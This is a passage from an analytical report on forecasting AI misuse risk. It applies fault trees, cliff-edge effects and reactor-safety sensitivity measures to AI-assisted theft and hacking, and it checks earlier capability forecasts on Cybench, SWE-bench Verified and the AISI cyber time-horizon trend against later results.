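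The 3% limit applies only to the kind of task tested. A hundred attempts at one puzzle aren't a hundred independent tests of hacking, so the limit across many different targets could be much higher.

### Cliff edges

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a cliff edge effect as a severe disturbance that arises when a slight change in a parameter or an input suddenly tips a nuclear facility from one state into another. For example, water just below the top of a sea wall does little harm, but a slight rise above it can flood the whole plant. Engineers used the term often after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

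Cliff edges are more likely when one parameter can affect many systems at once, as flooding can, according to a 2016 IAEA technical document. The capability score is that kind of parameter in an AI fault tree because it affects every assisted step. Even a smooth curve can have a cliff edge. In the three-step example with k = 4, the AND result rises from 0.01 to 0.5 over 6.6 index points, or less than six months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. With k = 1, the same rise takes 26 points, or nearly two years. When k = 4, a forecaster whose error is 6 points each way can't tell which side of the rise the next model will be on.

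Reactor designers respond with a safety margin, though the IAEA notes that they don't know exactly what value the parameter will reach or exactly where the cliff is. A developer is similarly uncertain about the next model's score and the midpoints. But the designers don't always have to locate the cliff, as long as they can show that the plant is far enough from it. Similarly, a developer may not need to know a step's midpoint if models still fail at the step after testers have finetuned them on it and given them much better tools than criminals have. This would show that some margin remains, though not how much.

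### When a jump changes little

Some fault trees give fairly stable results even if an ability appears abruptly, whether through a real jump or just a steep curve. The table shows the three-step AND gate with k = 4 and several changes to the steps.

| Steps in the AND gate | Score 0.5 | Score 1 | Score 1.5 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints 1, 1, 1 | 0.0017 | 0.125 | 0.68 | 403 |
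| The same, plus a fourth step fixed at 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 403 |
| Midpoints 0, 1, 2 | 0.0003 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 403 |
| Midpoints −1, 0, 1 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Midpoints 1, 1, 1, each with a floor of 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 80 |

The fourth step in the second row could be a corrupt bank employee whom the criminals need and rarely find, however good their AI is. Because the theft can't succeed without this person, the probability of theft can't exceed 0.01. It still changes by a factor of 403, because multiplying both probabilities by the same constant doesn't affect their ratio. This step therefore protects most against a harm that few people attempt. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, expected thefts still rise from 0.17 to 68.

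The rare step also has to remain necessary. If a better AI no longer needs the employee, the fixed step becomes one input of an OR gate and no longer limits the total. In its reactor guidance, the IAEA similarly warns that a low probability of core melt is no reason to leave the containment building unprotected against one.

An error in the score matters less when the midpoints are far apart, because it is less likely to carry the model past all of them. In the third row, a model that scores 1.5 has passed two midpoints but still usually fails at the third step. The AND result in that row takes about 10 index points to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, about 1.5 times as many as when the midpoints coincide. In the fourth row, the model already does two of the steps reliably, so only its chance of success at the last step still changes much with the score. There is some evidence that real steps differ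 in this way. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI helped more with three of the attackers' 14 objectives (getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage) than with the other 11, though this varied a lot between scenarios.

A floor reduces the factor because the probability can't fall very far if the model is less capable than forecast. An OR gate can also limit the effect of an error when one route already succeeds most of the time. If forged invoices succeed 90% of the time, a new ability that raises a second route's chance of success from 1% to 80% only raises the probability of theft from about 90% to 98%.

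### What an analyst should report

The full distribution of results is more informative than a single probability or a mean. The three-step example with k = 4 has an expected probability of 0.234, but none of its three possible results is close to that: there is a 1 in 4 chance of about 0.002, a 1 in 2 chance of 0.125 and a 1 in 4 chance of 0.68. The NRC recommends calculating both the mean and the distribution, and running the simulation until the mean stabilizes. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or 0.003 here after 10,000 runs. More runs make the mean more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the next model's score.

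The report should also give the chance that the model will score above the midpoint. In the earlier forecast, the score was 163 and the midpoint 164, with a combined error of 7 points. If 7 points is one standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution, that chance is 44%. For a very steep curve, it is close to the chance that the step succeeds, because the step almost always fails below the midpoint and almost always succeeds above it. An AND gate made of such steps depends on the highest midpoint, and an OR gate on the lowest. Someone who expects abilities to arrive abruptly can therefore still use a fault tree if they can estimate how likely the next model is to pass those midpoints.

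The choice of S-curve changes the result little near the midpoint but a great deal far below it. Besides the logistic, Sandberg and colleagues list other S-curves, including the error function, which comes from the normal distribution, and an algebraic curve that approaches its limits more slowly. If these two curves have the same midpoint as the logistic with k = 4, and the same slope there, the AND result at a score of 1.5 is between 0.62 and 0.72 across all three. At a score of 0, it ranges from 0.0000002 to 0.00015, a factor of more than 600. An analyst therefore shouldn't put much trust in a very small probability from a single formula.

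Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping several risk models and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Even if the models give different estimates of the amount of harm, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them, and knowing that may be more useful for a decision than an accurate total. Some conclusions don't depend on the curves. For example, in an AND gate, a check that stops half of all transfers halves the probability of theft at every capability score, as long as a better AI doesn't get around the check.

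Finally, the analyst should say which event's steepness matters most. For an AND gate, the sensitivity to one step's steepness is

∂ ln P/∂kᵢ = (c − mᵢ)(1 − pᵢ)

In the tree with midpoints at 0, 1 and 2 and k = 4, a forecast score of 1 gives a probability of 0.009. Halving the steepness of the first step lowers this by about 10%. Halving the second step's steepness changes nothing at the forecast score, because the model is at that step's midpoint, but it narrows the range of results for scores around the forecast. Halving the third step's steepness raises the probability to 0.059, more than six times as high. The steepness of the hardest step has the largest effect here, even though a flatter curve usually seems like the safer assumption.

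Risk achievement worth, a standard measure in reactor safety, is highest for the same step. It is the factor by which the top event's probability would rise if one event became certain, so it directly measures the effect of a sudden new ability. Under the reactor standard that the NRC cites, an event is significant if this factor is above 2. In the example, the factor is about 1.02 for the first step, 2 for the second and 56 for the third. The third step's factor falls to about 8 if the model scores 1.5, so the analyst should calculate it across the range of possible scores. Testing should focus mainly on the third step. Current models fail most often there, so its steepness is the hardest to measure, and testers may need thousands of attempts or results from easier versions of the task.

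## How earlier forecasts turned out

An analyst who allows 6 index points of error either way needs a reason to think 6 is about right. The best guide is how far off earlier forecasts were about models that nobody had trained yet. Few such forecasts exist, and nearly all concern capability rather than harm.

### Benchmark scores in January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how the best AI agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. They based their forecasts on release dates and Elo ratings. They made low-effort forecasts for their own simple setup and high-effort forecasts for the best public systems.

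For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with low effort and 87% with high effort. The high-effort forecast was about 6 points above the best score by then. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 80.0%, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site that relayed Anthropic's figures. Morph, a software vendor, gives 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The high-effort forecast also had scores reaching 90% around March 2026, which implied 81% by roughly October 2025. It was therefore about three months early, which is a small error for a forecast made 11 months ahead.

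The low-effort forecast is harder to judge because developers choose their own tools and prompts. A fair test would run Claude Opus 4.5 in Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup.

Some of the benchmark's problems are also flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. A score of 80.9% may therefore be close to the highest a model could reach without having seen the problems in training. But OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of them, which pushes scores up. The forecast came close to the published score, but that score is a poor measure of how well models fix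 bugs.

For Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card, or testing report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, scored 100%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected high-effort systems to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% two months before that interval began.

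Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles because of limits in its testing infrastructure. If the models had failed all five of the others, Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored 78%, still well above the forecast, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 87.5%, just short of 90%. The 89% figure for Opus 4.5 comes from a later model's system card, so Anthropic may have measured it with newer tools than it had in January. But Anthropic ran these tests at default settings and without extended thinking, so exceptional elicitation effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

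The third benchmark, RE-Bench, tests research engineering in machine learning. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73, on a scale where 1 is the expert baseline. They took their data from METR and didn't know the details of its setup, so only a new run by METR would be a fair test. Their 95% interval for reaching 1 is August 2025 to May 2033, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong even with a new run.

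Compared with their high-effort forecasts, the SWE-bench Verified score was 0.5 lower in log-odds and the Cybench score was 1.4 higher. Both forecasts used the same predicted Elo rating, and both success curves rise with that rating, so an error in the rating alone would have made both forecasts too low or both too high. Taken at face value, the results mean that at least one of the curves linking rating to score was wrong.

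The flawed problems weaken this argument. If 84% was the most a model could score, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 97% of the solvable problems, and the SWE-bench forecast underestimated its ability too. Faster growth in general capability could then explain both errors. A measure of general capability that doesn't depend on one benchmark would help show how much of the Cybench error came from the trend.

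### The capability index kept to its trend

Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult date, September 2024, for the backtest in which their trend was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A backtest is easier than a real forecast because researchers choose the method after seeing the data. The trend that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025 allows a stricter test. Their forecast of about 4.4 units is for October 2028, but the trend can be checked before then. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, growth of 13 index points a year gives 164 by September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's new model scored 167. The projection was only 3 points too low, and the score falls within the earlier worked forecast of 157 to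 169 for a model released a year after GPT-5.

The forecast depends on which years the trend covers. A forecaster who used the rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, would have predicted 159, 8 points too low. The later rate, about 16 points a year, gives 168. But a forecaster following the researchers' own method for detecting accelerations wouldn't have switched to the later rate, because the method required growth to at least double and they measured a 1.95-fold increase.

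The rate has been steady since then. Epoch AI estimated it at about 15 points a year using data up to December 2025, and at 14 points a year since September 2024 using data up to September 2026. One model's score is a weak test, but together these estimates show that simple extrapolation of the index has worked reasonably well since the change in 2024.

This puts a rough limit on how much of the Cybench error came from the trend. Suppose Pimpale and colleagues' trend in general capability was off by as much as the pre-2024 rate, which missed by 8 index points after a year. At a steepness of 0.1, that is an error of 0.8 in log-odds, a little over half of the Cybench error of 1.4. The rest would then have to come from the link between general capability and cybersecurity, or from elicitation. The estimate assumes that Cybench has that steepness and that the five missing puzzles are no harder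 than the others.

Such a weak link wouldn't be unusual. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' single score explains about 71% of the variation on average. They suggest extrapolating a benchmark's own results if the score fits it badly.

### Cyber tasks and the AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has done this for cybersecurity. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses an 80% time horizon like METR's. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

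In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from the first reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. By May, AISI had also tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and each was well above both trends.

AISI says its curve isn't a prediction, so this comparison tests the forecast someone would have made by extending it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If it was on the trend, the best horizon seven months later should have been 29 minutes at the slower rate or 45 minutes at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

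AISI had checked how much the February estimate depended on individual models by leaving out each one in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range reflects only differences among the models already tested. It doesn't show whether the next model will follow the same trend, so a forecaster shouldn't use it as the forecast's margin of error.

It isn't clear whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend. The size of the jump is also uncertain because of the test's limitations. The longest task takes experts 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 completed five of those six every time under the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

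The token limit could also have hidden some earlier progress. AISI keeps it fixed so that results are comparable over time, but says recent models benefit more than older ones from larger budgets. For a criminal who can pay for 100 million tokens, the gap between recent and older models would be even wider than the trend shows.

Over the same period, the capability index continued to rise by about 14 points a year. AISI calculated that METR's time horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. The jump therefore seems to have been larger in cybersecurity than in software generally, although METR's test also has few long tasks and could have missed part of a jump. A forecaster could have predicted the index almost correctly and still set the probabilities of the steps in a fault tree about hacking much too low.

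AISI's simulated attacks show a similar change. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. An earlier version that AISI tested did less well, so a developer that tested only once would have missed the improvement.

These results give some support to people who expect abilities to arrive abruptly, since the success rate for a whole attack rose from zero to more than half in a few months. But AISI also records how many of the 32 steps each model completes on average, which can show progress before any model completes the whole attack. AISI had published no newer estimate of the cyber trend by 18 June 2026.

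### The experts' record

Experts can misjudge the rate of progress even when they forecast without a formula. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The GovAI survey on computer worms also seems to have underestimated progress, and Halstead and Righetti now call its dates conservative.

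This is a reason not to rely only on experts for the capability score. It is weaker evidence about the success curves, for which SaferAI asked experts what criminals could do with an AI of stated ability. Someone can expect AI to solve a puzzle later than it does and still judge correctly what a criminal could do with that AI. Nobody knows whether the experts are better at judging what criminals could do, because no one has checked their answers against actual crimes.

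### When the risk models' benchmarks ran out

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the damage from AI that saturates Cybench and BountyBench. The top of the Cybench scale is Randsubware, the 38th of 42 puzzles in order of difficulty. (The original Cybench paper had 40 puzzles, and the online collection has two more.) When SaferAI ran its final simulations in October 2025, it used 55% as the best Cybench score. About four months later, Claude Opus 4.6 completed every puzzle that Anthropic gave it.

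Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 Cybench puzzles that its developer ran, which falls just short of saturation under SaferAI's most cautious rule. The rule counts puzzles that weren't run as failures and assumes that the successes were on the easiest ones. The model therefore gets credit for everything up to the 35th-easiest puzzle, EzMaze, which is one level below Randsubware on SaferAI's ten-level scale. But a perfect score on the attempted puzzles leaves almost no room to measure later models, so the Cybench half of the scale was effectively used up for forecasting.

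BountyBench is less clear. The top of its scale is a flaw in software called PyTorch Lightning, which SaferAI ranks as the hardest of 47 tasks. The best agent in SaferAI's data, built on OpenAI's o3, had found five of the flaws, with three tries at each. To place it on the scale, SaferAI added up the ranks of those five tasks:

3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would take the total past 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to complete the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had actually completed only two of those, along with three much harder ones. SaferAI had no results for newer models and considered running the tests itself. It is therefore still unknown whether any model has saturated BountyBench, or when one will.

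SaferAI's fault tree uses Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. An analyst with only these scores would have to put some steps at the top of their curves and leave others at the level of a 2025 model. The result would describe an attacker with uneven skills who may not exist, and the estimated damage could be far too low.

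Tests for other risks have the same problem. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi discusses that model's system card and complains that the autonomy tests are "fully saturated" and that Anthropic is relying on impressions instead.

### Harm forecasts remain unscored

No one appears to have published a comparison of a forecast AI harm probability with what actually happened. SaferAI says readers shouldn't treat its results as predictions of real risk in the coming years. It also says that no objectively verifiable data link benchmark scores to how much AI helps attackers.

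Scoring a forecast of how often criminals succeed would take a lot of data. Suppose a risk model predicts that 8% of attempts will succeed and an analyst predicts 4%. A standard statistical test would need about 230 attempts to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart. The count would have to include failures, which rarely become public. Annual losses are easier to find, but they depend on much more than AI. SaferAI notes that ransom payments can fluctuate wildly from year to year.

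Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to score. If one forecaster gives a 5% chance of a major attack this year, another gives 15%, and no attack happens, the first scores slightly better but neither is refuted. Many forecasts are also conditional. Respondents in the GovAI survey assumed that anyone could download a very capable AI without safeguards, so a year in which nobody can do so doesn't test their answers.

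Before the model comes out, an analyst can still prepare for later scoring by recording the date, the exact event, the assumed level of access and the probability of each step. The forecasts for individual steps could probably be scored first, because simulated attacks can test those steps within weeks, although they can't show how a real bank or clerk would respond.

### What the errors mean for the three positions

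A wrong growth rate is the easiest error to correct. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 in a single revision. If 4.7 months was right, a forecaster using 8 would have underestimated the horizon by 17% after three months and by about half after a year. This is a reason to measure often and keep a margin. It is only weak evidence against extrapolation, since the capability index followed a steady trend once forecasters used the newer rate.

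People who distrust extrapolation have a stronger case when a forecast gets the link between general capability and a particular domain wrong. The index stayed close to its trend while Cybench scores and AISI's cyber results ran far ahead of theirs. AISI forecast the domain directly, which is a sensible response, but its February trend was out of date by May. Progress on the steps in a fault tree can therefore be uneven even when the average rises smoothly. Earlier models had already solved many of the same tasks, though, so the evidence doesn't show that abilities usually appear from nothing.

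The Cybench error also gives some idea of how wide a margin should be. At a steepness of 0.1, it was about 14 index points over 11 months. The example margin worked out earlier allowed 8 points for measurement error and later elicitation, on top of expected progress. If the Cybench error had built up evenly, it would have used up nearly all of that allowance in six months. A developer that tests once a year would therefore need a wider margin for hacking than in that example, and one that tests every three months could use a narrower one.

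A test without enough hard tasks weakens the third position most, because a developer can't tell how far a model is above the top of the scale. It also leaves forecasters who extrapolate trends without new data. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon, GPT-5 has a horizon of about three hours, and the best model a year later should have one of about 23 hours. METR's tasks can't reliably measure a horizon that long, so nobody can tell whether the forecast was right. A developer in this situation has to rely on older trends or on experts working with the model, and should widen the margin until it has a harder test.

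The table lists the forecasts and the main reason for each error, where there is enough evidence to identify one.

| Forecast | Date and method | Prediction | Outcome | Main reason for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | February 2025, from release date through Elo rating | 54% with low effort, 87% with high effort | 80.9% in the developer's own setup | Unclear, because of flawed problems and different setups |
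| Cybench, January 2026 | Same | 55% with low effort, 66% with high effort | 89% on 35 of 40 puzzles | Probably the link to cybersecurity, with some error in the trend |
| RE-Bench, January 2026 | Same | 0.73 | Not scored | Needs a run in the original setup |
| Capability index, year from September 2024 | Backtest published in December 2025, straight line | Continued growth at the old rate | Slightly faster growth | Wrong growth rate, as reasoning models appeared |
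| Capability index, September 2026 | Trend published in December 2025, extended from GPT-5 | 164 | 167 | Within the usual scatter between models |
| Length of cyber tasks | November 2025, exponential curve | Doubling every 8 months | Revised to 4.7 months in February 2026 | Wrong growth rate |
| Length of cyber tasks | February 2026, exponential curve | Doubling every 4.7 months | Two models well above the trend by May 2026 | Wrong growth rate or a one-off jump, on a test near its ceiling |
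| Expert panel on AI progress | Survey, reported in 2026 | Slower progress | Benchmark results ahead of the median expert | Expected growth too slow |
| Cyber damage from AI that saturates both benchmarks | Late 2025, expert and simulated estimates | More damage than with the AI of late 2025 | Cybench nearly or fully saturated by February 2026, damage not scored | No suitable harm data, and no estimates above the top of the scale |
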